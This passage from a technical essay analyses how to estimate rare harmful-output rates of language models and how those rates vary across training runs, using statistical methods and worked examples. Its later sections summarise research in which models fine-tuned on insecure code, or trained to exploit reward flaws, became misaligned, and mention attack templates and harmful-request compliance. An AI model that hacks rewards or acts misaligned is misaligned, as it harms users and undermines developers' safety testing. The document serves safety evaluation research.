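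Importance sampling outperformed QLD in Wu and Hilton's 2024 comparison, but they had first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment and fixed a bug in the public QLD code. It also added a new method, GA-AMLS, which estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations and keeps roughly the 40% closest to producing the target. It copies these to get back to 2,000, then changes the copies at random without letting them drop below that stage's cutoff. It repeats this until the activations produce the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so twenty stages at 40% would give about 10⁻⁸.

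The table gives the average loss (lower is better) in the tests, for true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each cell lists the results for models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | Loss treating over- and underestimates about equally | Loss penalising underestimates more |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, gradients | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
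| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Importance sampling now comes last, because its estimates often fell to zero for the rarest targets. QLD tends to overestimate, which helps it when the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its errors are more scattered, and it took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. GA-AMLS's advantage on the balanced loss became less consistent when Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets whose true rates they knew least precisely.

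Neither activation method is accurate enough to detect modest differences between runs. In repeated tests, the errors of GA-AMLS had a standard deviation across targets of 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. For QLD, the factor was between about 4 and 60. These tests measured single-token failures on artificial inputs, in models with at most four layers. Angell and colleagues' better results for importance sampling are consistent with these, because they concern whole outputs to fixed prompts and mostly much higher probabilities.

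### Extreme-value extrapolation

The worst prompt in a set of a million is usually worse than the worst in a set of a thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how much worse from the small set alone. They estimate the failure probability q for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Extending the line from a share of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 gives a forecast of the highest score among 100,000 prompts.

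In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

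The worst prompt's probability differs from the run's failure rate, p. Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure when the model answers n prompts once each. Averaged over independently drawn prompts, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20, so they are far too inaccurate to detect a fivefold difference between runs.

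The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can change it considerably. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, with no change in their distribution. The tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and most of them measured the probability of one specific harmful text because calculating it took little compute, although a model can give the same information in many other words.

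Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate each prompt's probability of producing any harmful output, then forecast the worst case without fitting a line. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is about 1 − F(t)ⁿ. This worked well when they forecast from 30% of their reworded requests to the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. The method also can't forecast a failure probability higher than the highest in the test set.

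### Estimator noise and searches tuned on another run

With any of these methods, repeating the estimate on a fixed model measures the estimator's random noise, not how much failure rates vary when a developer retrains the model. Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates five times for each of 264 targets and reported the spread as "run-to-run" variation, meaning runs of the estimator rather than training runs. In each group of tests, the median standard deviation was at most 0.10 powers of ten (about 26%) for GA-AMLS and at most 0.04 for QLD.

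Repeated estimates can agree closely and still all be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If an estimator's error also changes from one trained model to the next, it creates false between-run variance, just as a judge's false positives do. Parulekar and Liu did not retrain their models, so their study could not measure the size of this effect. A tester can look for it by applying the estimator to a more common failure in every run and comparing the estimates with direct counts.

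Reusing a search on another run causes a different error. Suppose a tester tunes an importance-sampling substitute on run A and then uses it for run B. Run B produces two kinds of harmful output, each with probability 0.0001, so its failure rate is 0.0002. Run A produces only the first kind, so the substitute produces that kind 10% of the time and the second kind once in a million samples. In a test of 1,000 samples, the tester will see about 100 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 0.001, and these contribute 0.0001 to the estimate. The second kind will be absent from about 999 in 1,000 such tests, and when it does appear, a single occurrence will add 0.1. The estimate is therefore unbiased but nearly always about half the true rate, and repeating the test will usually give the same wrong answer.

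A list of prompts that broke run A has the same weakness, since run B may fail on different prompts. The tester should therefore tune the search separately on each run, with the same procedure and budget. Angell and colleagues did this for each of their models. Another option is to combine the searches from all the runs and apply the combined search to every run, so that each run is tested for the kinds of failure found in the others.

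Even a combined search can miss some kinds of failure, so each run also needs a test on ordinary random outputs. The upper limit on the failure rate from that test covers any failures the searches missed. An importance-sampling estimate can be much lower than this limit, but it is valid only if the search covered every important way the run can fail.

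## Separating sampling noise from differences between runs

To find out whether training runs differ in their true failure rates, the tester calculates how much the failure counts would vary from sampling noise alone and compares this with how much they actually vary.

### An invented example with eight runs

Suppose a developer trains eight models with one recipe and tests each on 100,000 outputs, using a fresh random prompt for every output. Suppose also that the models fail 3, 7, 4, 22, 9, 5, 61 and 9 times. The total is 120 failures, an average of 15 per run, so the estimate of μ, the recipe's mean failure rate, is 0.015%.

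If every run had that rate, the counts would be binomial with a mean of 15 and a variance of almost exactly 15. About 95% of counts would lie between 8 and 22, but five of these eight lie outside that range. The dispersion test turns this comparison into one number. If x_j is the count for run j, x̄ the mean count and n the number of outputs per run, then

D = Σ(x_j − x̄)² / [x̄(1 − x̄/n)]

The squared deviations add up to 2,666, and dividing by 15 gives a D of about 178. If the runs shared one rate, D would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. This is one fewer than the number of runs because the mean is calculated from the same eight counts. D would then average 7 and exceed 14.1 only 5% of the time. Sampling noise has essentially no chance of producing 178, so the runs' true rates must differ.

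When runs have different numbers of outputs, the tester compares rates instead of counts. D is then the sum of n_j(p̂_j − p̂)² over the runs, divided by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂_j is the measured failure rate of run j and p̂ is total failures divided by total outputs.

The test shows that the rates differ but not by how much. The tester can estimate the size of the differences with the two-level model, in which the variance of the counts is the sampling variance plus the variance between runs. The sample variance of the eight counts is 2,666/7, or about 381. Subtracting the sampling variance of 15 leaves 366, whose square root is 19.1 failures per 100,000 outputs. This gives estimates of 0.019% for τ and 3.66 × 10⁻⁸ for τ². These are called moment estimates because they come from setting the observed mean and variance equal to their expected values. The relative spread, τ/μ, is 19.1/15, or about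 1.3.

This estimate depends heavily on the worst run, which contributes 141 of D's 178. Without that run, D is 29 on 6 degrees of freedom, still far more than sampling noise would produce, but τ/μ falls to 0.68. If the run with 22 failures is also removed, D is 5.3 on 5 degrees of freedom, and the remaining six runs show no detectable differences. Eight runs are enough to establish that the rates differ, but too few to estimate τ precisely. Likelihood and Bayesian fits can give a range for τ. This sensitivity is not a reason for the developer to drop the two bad runs, since the recipe produced them and they account for 83 of the 120 failures.

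Subtracting the mean from the variance can also give a negative number. Counts of 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of 1 and a mean of 5, so the estimated between-run variance is −4. Analysts then report zero, although these counts are also compatible with moderate differences between runs.

### A small correlation with a large effect

Another way to express the between-run variance is the intra-run correlation, which is the correlation between the failure indicators of two outputs of the same run. The formula is the one for outputs to the same prompt, with runs in place of prompts:

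ρ = τ² / [μ(1 − μ)]

In the eight-run example it is about 0.00024.

A correlation of 0.00024 looks negligible, but only because failures are so rare. If a tester picks a run at random and sees one output fail, the probability that another output of that run fails rises from 0.015% to 0.039%, a factor of 2.6. The effect on a run's count also grows with the number of outputs, since the two-level model gives the count a variance of

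nμ(1 − μ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the binomial variance. The factor in brackets is 1 + 99,999 × 0.000244, so the variance of a run's count is about 25 times the binomial value.

Medical researchers use the same factor, called the design effect, in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole clinics or villages, rather than individual patients, to a treatment. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* explains that they multiply the number of patients an individually randomised trial would need by the design effect.

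Ignoring the factor makes the estimated average look much more precise than it is. A developer who pooled all 800,000 outputs as if they came from one model would calculate a standard error of 1.4 for the mean of 15 failures per 100,000. The standard error based on the spread between the eight runs is 6.9. The 800,000 outputs therefore estimate μ only about as precisely as 31,500 outputs would if each came from a separate run.

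Intra-run correlations for common and rare failures are not directly comparable. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* lists correlations within centres for severe complications of pregnancy and childbirth. The correlation was 0.248 for postpartum haemorrhage, which had a prevalence of 12.5%, and 0.005 for uterine rupture, which had a prevalence of 0.3%. Solving the formula for the relative spread gives τ/μ = √(ρ(1 − μ)/μ), which is about 1.3 for both. Relative to the average rate, the centres therefore differed about as much on rupture as on haemorrhage. The figure for rupture is rough, because the 95% interval for its correlation runs from below 0.001 to 0.011. Even so, the design effect for rupture was 2.12, which means clustering roughly doubled the variance.

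The variance formula needs the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes themselves, but software for logistic models may report a "latent" correlation, which describes a hidden score behind each outcome. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that latent correlations for clinical events in diabetes patients were much larger than correlations between the outcomes. If the log-odds of failure in the eight-run example varied between runs along a normal curve, a relative spread of 1.3 would correspond to a latent correlation of about 0.23, over 900 times the outcome correlation of 0.00024.

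### How many failures reveal a difference

For rare failures, the variance of a run's count simplifies. Writing m for nμ, the expected number of failures per run, it is approximately

m · [1 + m(τ/μ)²]

The between-run variance therefore equals the sampling variance when m(τ/μ)² is 1. The same two terms appear in the formula for event rates in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. One is the rate divided by the observation time in each cluster, and the other is the squared rate times the square of the coefficient of variation, τ/μ. Setting them equal gives the same rule.

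| Relative spread between runs (τ/μ) | Expected failures per run at which the two variances are equal | Outputs per run, if the mean rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2,500 |

In the eight-run example, sampling noise and differences between runs contribute equally to the variance in failure counts at about 0.6 expected failures per run, or 4,100 outputs. Sampling noise accounts for most of the variance when there are fewer expected failures than this, and differences between runs account for most of it when there are many more. At 100,000 outputs per run, the between-run variance is 24 times the sampling variance. At 1,000 outputs, it would be only a quarter of the sampling variance, and the tester would expect about one failure from all eight runs together, too few to compare them.

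Small counts can look different and still contain almost no information about the runs. Suppose three runs of another recipe fail 0, 3 and 1 times in 100,000 outputs each. D is 3.5 on 2 degrees of freedom, but the chi-squared approximation is unreliable for counts this low, so an exact calculation is better. If the runs have equal rates, each of the four failures is equally likely to come from any of them, and a split at least this uneven happens a third of the time, so the runs show no detectable difference.

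The test had little chance of detecting a difference between runs. With four failures in total, it would have reached the usual 5% threshold only if all four were in the same run. If one run's failure rate were six times that of each of the others, that would happen 32% of the time. The moment estimate of τ/μ from these counts is 0.75, but the counts are compatible with both no spread and more spread than in the eight-run example.

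### Noise from a fixed set of prompts

When all the runs answer the same prompts, part of the noise from the choice of prompts cancels, so the binomial sampling variance is too large. A prompt on which every run fails, for example, adds one failure to every count and creates no differences between runs. Let ε_i be the probability that a randomly chosen run fails on prompt i, with one output per prompt. If failures on different prompts were unrelated, the measured rate would vary between runs with variance

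(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Any further variance means that some runs fail more often across the prompts in general. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved that the following quantity is an unbiased estimator of τ², averaging over random choices of the test set:

[n/(n − 1)] · [observed variance of the measured rate − (1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)]

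The proof writes the variance of a run's measured rate as a sum of one variance for each test item and one covariance for each pair of items. The item variances are noise from the finite test set. The average covariance between two items equals the variance of the true rate, because failures on separate items rise and fall together only if the run as a whole is better or worse. Subtracting the item variances and rescaling leaves this average covariance.

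Jordan applied the estimator to small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures with 10,000 test images. He trained 60,000 networks in each of four settings, which differed in the number of passes through the data. After 64 passes, the networks' test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Unrelated errors alone would have given a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The excess corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in the networks' true accuracy.

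A simpler check gave the same result. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on one half. On the other half, those networks were only 0.02 points better than average, so choosing a seed by its test score would have gained almost nothing.

The binomial formula would have been misleading here because it gives a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, more than the networks showed, which would have made the moment estimate negative. The two formulas give nearly the same result when rare failures are spread thinly over many prompts, because every ε_i is then small, but they differ when a few prompts cause failures in most runs.

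Other settings had much more real variation:

| Models and test | Standard deviation of measured accuracy, in points | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet classifiers | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

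BERT-base and BERT-large are two sizes of an early language model, and fine-tuning the larger one was known to be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned each of them 1,000 times on the same task. The measured standard deviations across runs differ by a factor of less than three, but after removing sampling noise they differ by a factor of ten.

The 1,000 ImageNet classifiers had nearly the same true accuracy on pictures like their training data, but they varied noticeably more when Jordan tested them on other kinds of pictures. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.18 points on each of two such collections and 0.26 points on a third, made of sketches.

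These measurements are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are small and old and their errors weren't rare. The estimator is still useful because its proof holds for any definition of error. It requires each run's result on each prompt, and many runs when the real differences between runs are small. In the 64-pass setting, the real variance was about 5% of the observed variance. A variance estimated from eight runs has a standard error of about half its value, so eight runs could not have detected the real variance.

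*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which changes with the sampling seed, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Retraining a model and testing it on the same questions each time doesn't reveal data noise. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second isn't reliably better, even if both would give the same answers again, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

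Wang also explains why a shortcut for measuring prediction noise fails for retrained models. The shortcut is to calculate the variance of the score on each question separately and add up the variances, which is far more precise than comparing the average scores of a few repetitions. This works for sampling seeds because the randomness in one answer is independent of the randomness in the next. But a training seed affects the answers to all the questions together, so the sum leaves out the covariance between questions, which Jordan's estimator measures.

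How much the training seed matters seems to depend on the benchmark. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More of the pairs differed significantly than chance would explain on Natural Questions, which tests question answering, but fewer did on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning.

### Twenty-seven programs with one specification

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports real failure counts from an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested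 reference program.

Six programs never failed. The other 21 failed 2, 4, 53, 62, 71, 80, 92, 97, 115, 260, 264, 269, 323, 427, 554, 883, 936, 1,149, 1,368, 2,297 and 9,656 times. Treating the specification as the recipe and the programs as runs, the same calculations give:

| | Eight invented runs | 27 programs | 26 programs, without the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failures | 15 | 702 | 358 |
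| D (degrees of freedom) | 178 (7) | 129,500 (26) | 21,400 (25) |
| Relative spread, τ/μ | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Correlation within a run or program | 0.00024 | 0.0050 | 0.00085 |
| Variance of a count, relative to binomial | 25 | 5,000 | 850 |

The binomial variance of about 702 is not exactly the right sampling term because the programs shared their inputs, but this makes no practical difference here, since the variance of the counts is about 3.5 million. The worst program affects the estimate of τ/μ much more, because it accounts for just over half of all the failures. The estimate is therefore uncertain even with 27 programs and 19,000 failures, although it is well above 1 with or without that program.

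The two universities used different computers and compilers, so the programs may not be fully exchangeable. Programs from Virginia averaged 433 failures and those from Irvine 837. But the worst program overall came from Irvine, and without it the Irvine average falls to 318, so the counts are not clear evidence of a difference between the universities.

The differences between programs came from specific mistakes. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, between none and seven in each program. The program with seven faults failed 883 times, while the program that failed most often had only three faults. One fault, a wrong array index, caused 1,297 failures. The same mistake could also cause different numbers of failures. Two programmers overlooked the same case in a geometry problem, which caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other.

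We can't estimate τ/μ for training runs from these 27 programs, because programmers differ in skill and experience, whereas runs of one recipe differ only in their randomness. The acceptance tests also removed some of the worst programs' faults before failures were counted, which probably made the spread smaller. But the experiment does show that rare failure rates can vary by a factor of thousands among products built to the same specification, even when all of them have passed the same kind of test.

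It also led two statisticians to warn against confusing the tested programs with the population they came from. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already treated a program's failure probability as a random variable that changes with each new selection of programmers. They compared the distinction to the difference between one hardware device's reliability and the average reliability of its type.

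Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, estimated the mean failure probability of the 27 programs as 0.00069978, with a standard deviation of 0.00000616. (Their mean is slightly below 0.000702 because the summary they worked from contains 68 fewer failures.) The estimate's standard deviation is less than 1% of the mean, but it covers only the error from choosing inputs at random. They stress that it applies to the average of these 27 programs, not to predictions about the population of programmers.

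The standard deviation between programs, estimated from the counts for each program, is 0.00187, so the standard error of the mean as an estimate for the population is 0.00187/√27, or 0.00036. This is 58 times the standard error for the tested set and about half the mean.

Lee and Eckhardt also report the standard deviation, across random inputs, of the share of the 27 programs that fail. They call this quantity τ, but it differs from the τ of the two-level model. Its value is 0.00616, and they suggest that it indicates how much the estimates would vary with a different set of programmers. But they calculate it from variation between inputs, and it is about 17 times the standard deviation of the average failure rate for a new set of 27 programs, which is 0.00036 when estimated from each program's failure count.

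## Why rare failure rates can vary more between runs than average scores

The eight invented runs differed widely in failure rate, whereas Jordan's image classifiers barely differed in true accuracy. There are reasons to expect this contrast more generally when variation is measured relative to the mean rate (τ/μ). In absolute terms, a rare failure rate nearly always varies less than an average score. A one-in-a-million rate that triples rises by 0.0002 percentage points, while a 20% rate that becomes 21% rises by one point.

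Rare failure rates can vary more between runs, relative to their mean, than common ones can. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the ratio of the between-run standard deviation τ to the mean rate μ can't exceed √((1 − μ)/μ). This limit is 2 for a mean rate of 20% and about 1,000 for a mean rate of one in a million, though the actual ratio may be far lower.

Sampling noise alone can make rare failure rates seem to vary more between runs, relative to their mean, than common ones. Comparing them fairly requires estimates of τ/μ that exclude this noise.

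### Small changes matter more in the tail

Suppose each output has a hidden score for how far the model leans towards a bad answer, and the output fails when its score passes a fixed threshold. If the scores follow a normal curve, a failure rate of 20% puts the threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, and a rate of one in a million puts it 4.75 above. A new training run might move the mean slightly or change the spread. The table shows how much each failure rate would rise, as a percentage of itself:

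| Change in the new run | Rate of 20% | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 15% | 39% | 63% |
| Spread of scores widens by 5% | 6% | 63% | 199% |
| Log-odds of failure rise by 0.173 | 15% | 19% | 19% |

When the mean rises by a small amount, δ standard deviations, the relative increase in the failure rate is about δ times the ratio of the normal curve's height at the threshold to the area beyond it. That ratio is 1.4 for the 20% rate and 4.9 for the one-in-a-million rate. If the mean score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, τ/μ would be about 0.14 for the common failure and 0.52 for the rare one.

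Widening the spread affects rare failures more because it has the same effect as moving the thresholds closer, and the shift is larger for distant thresholds. A 5% increase in the spread is equivalent to moving the nearer threshold 0.04 standard deviations closer and the farther one 0.23 standard deviations closer.

The last row of the table shows that this argument depends heavily on the normal curve. A log-odds shift of 0.173 raises the 20% rate by 15%, the same as the shift in the mean does, but it raises the one-in-a-million rate by only 19%. A small log-odds shift changes a rate p by a proportion of about (1 − p) times the shift, so the 20% rate changes proportionally about 0.8 times as much as the rare one. An analyst who assumes that runs differ by equal amounts in log-odds for every kind of failure therefore also assumes that rare failure rates vary proportionally only slightly more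 than a 20% failure rate.

Other tail shapes give different results. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assumed a nearly exponential tail for their scores. With such a tail, an increase in the mean raises all rare rates by the same proportion, but a 5% wider spread raises a one-in-a-thousand rate by 39% and a one-in-a-million rate by 93%. If the tail follows a power law, which falls more slowly than an exponential, a wider spread also raises all rare rates by the same proportion. Nobody knows which shape describes the harmful outputs of a large language model, so the threshold calculation shows only that a large contrast is possible.

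*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports an experiment with a real threshold. Le and Cao trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and ran a program that tries to prove that no small alteration to an image can change the model's answer. At one size of alteration, the program found a proof for an average of 54.3% of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between models. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points. Part of that contrast is artificial, because Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%. But the differences in robustness were real, since the models' results on one half of the images correlated at 0.966 or more with their results on the other half.

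Le and Cao also varied the size of the alteration, which moves the threshold. If we count an image without a proof as a failure, the failure rate was 78% for the largest alteration, 46% for the middle one and 18% for the smallest. The relative spread rose as failures became less common, from 0.26 to 0.63 to 1.2. Equal log-odds shifts would produce most of this rise. By the (1 − p) rule, they should make the relative spread grow about 3.7-fold between 78% and 18%, and it grew 4.6-fold. The rise also resembles the effect in the table, but all three failure rates are too high to separate the two explanations.

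### Few failing prompts, little cancellation

An average score combines results on thousands of prompts, and a run that does worse on some of them will usually do better on others. Rare failures may come from only a handful of prompts, so these differences between runs are less likely to cancel out.

Suppose a model's failures come equally from m prompts, and the failure rate on each varies between runs with relative spread c. If the rates vary independently, the variance of their total is m times the variance of one, so its standard deviation is √m times as large. The mean of the total is m times as large. The relative spread of the total is therefore

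c/√m

With c = 1, the total varies by 1% across 10,000 prompts, by 10% across 100, and by 50% across four.

Prompts rarely contribute equally. If prompt i causes a share w_i of all failures on average, the relative spread becomes c√(Σw_i²). If one prompt causes half of the failures, the relative spread stays above c/2, however many prompts share the rest. Such concentration is plausible for rare failures, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

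Training runs can disagree on many individual examples and still have similar average scores, when their differences cancel out in the average. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. Accuracy on 9,815 standard test examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a gap of about 120 examples between the best and worst runs. But two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples on average, or nearly 680.

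The argument weakens quickly if the prompts' failure rates rise and fall together. If the rates on any two prompts have correlation r across runs, the relative spread of the total is

c · √(r + (1 − r)/m)

With c = 1 and r = 0.1, the total over 10,000 prompts varies by 32% between runs, and the total over four prompts varies by 57%. The second figure is less than twice the first, whereas without correlation it was fifty times as large. A run that is less cautious in general would produce this kind of correlation.

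Failure rates on particular prompts do vary between runs. In the 150-model study, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models trained with different pretraining seeds, and the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs. This doesn't show that the rates vary independently, and the formula can't predict anything about a real training recipe without a value for r.

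### Weak constraints on unusual inputs

Many models with different weights can do equally well on the same training data but behave differently on inputs unlike that data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Chance determines which of these models a developer gets.

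D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic, in which an infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and is infectious for an average of D days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so this difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and about 5% in the second. In their simulations, pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returned different pairs depending on its starting point.

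They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not clearly predict its accuracy on the altered ones. Jordan found a similar but smaller contrast with unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

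The 100 BERT runs give a more extreme example. A model can do well on the standard examples with a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. McCoy and colleagues tested the runs on sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, averaging 19% with a standard deviation of 17 points. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so the initial weights and data order decide which one a run finds. All the runs started from the same pretrained model, and they suspected that repeating pretraining would increase the variation.

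D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT model five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but how strongly the models linked professions with one gender varied far more. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Unusual inputs don't always increase the variation. When McCoy and colleagues turned the first sentence into the passive, as in "The student was stopped by the doctor", every run used the shortcut, and none got more than 4% right. The accuracy of the 50 image classifiers also varied little on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Two classifiers gave different answers for about half of the pictures, but these differences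 largely cancelled out in their overall accuracy.

If underspecification explains the variation, runs with the same training loss should sometimes behave differently outside the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested this on one fine-tuning task known to make models broadly misaligned. The researchers changed the learning schedule to try to steer training towards other solutions that fitted the data just as well. They found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This counts against underspecification as the explanation for this task, though a search over learning schedules can miss solutions that a new seed would reach.

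### Seed studies of misaligned behaviour

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Because this behaviour is very different from what the model was fine-tuned to do, it is a natural place to look for differences between runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code. They gave every resulting model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would treat someone who had betrayed them, and an automated judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three more were with one seed but not the other:

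| Model | Drop in alignment score, first seed | Drop in alignment score, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (significant) | 4.42 (significant) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 (significant) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 (significant) |

The finding of two in 12 can suggest more variation than the study shows. Two runs with the same true effect can land on opposite sides of the significance cutoff, so a significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other isn't evidence that the runs differ. The scores fell with both seeds in all five models in the table. Two seeds per model are too few for a useful estimate of τ, and the study measured average alignment scores rather than rare failure rates.

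The timing of misalignment could still make runs differ. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at several points during the 40 or so training steps. The last test at which Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped at step 20 would have got one model that passed and one that didn't, from the same recipe.

Researchers who retrained models and measured their compliance with harmful requests have found modest relative variation. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The highest rate was 1.12 times the lowest, and some of this gap is sampling noise.

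Combining single runs from separate studies wouldn't give a reliable τ either. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that studies also differ in their models, data and fine-tuning settings. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating training within one study, with four or five runs per condition. It examines models that become misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their reinforcement learning rewards. The error bars in its main chart are based on pooled test results and, according to an appendix, can understate the variation between runs. The analysis in the appendix therefore reduces each run to one score and compares the scores. With so few runs, the p-value can't fall below 0.008, even if every run in one condition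 scores higher than every run in the other.

A brief search found no developer report of misalignment rates for several training runs of the same commercial model recipe. Such reports may exist, but most public evidence on run-to-run variation comes from small models and fine-tuning.

### Runs that fall into distinct groups

The threshold and averaging arguments describe runs that differ by degrees. Runs might instead fall into separate groups, as in the invented recipe with one bad run in ten. If a share w of runs is bad and the others almost never fail, then

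τ/μ ≈ √((1 − w)/w)

If all bad runs fail at the same rate and the other runs never fail, the standard deviation of the failure rate across runs is 3 times its mean when one run in ten is bad, and about 10 times its mean when one in a hundred is. If the bad runs fail on 1% of outputs and otherwise match the good ones, their accuracy is at most one percentage point lower, which may be too small to notice in an average score.

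The best evidence for such groups comes from a study of capabilities, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). Zhao, Qin and colleagues replaced the last layers of a pretrained half-billion-parameter language model with random weights, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and 10% multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times with different random weights. One group of models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned the answer format, and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing.

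Accuracy could split the models into two groups artificially, because an answer in a nearly correct format still scores zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked the models' loss, which changes smoothly, and also found two groups. A statistical test rejected a distribution with a single peak (p < 0.001).

The split appeared only near a transition. With 5% multiple-choice questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero, and with more than 20%, all of them learned the format. A model three times as large learned it in every run at 10%, but its runs also split into groups at lower shares. In separate experiments with small models trained to add numbers, the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped. With only one run at each size, the ability would have seemed to appear at a fixed size.

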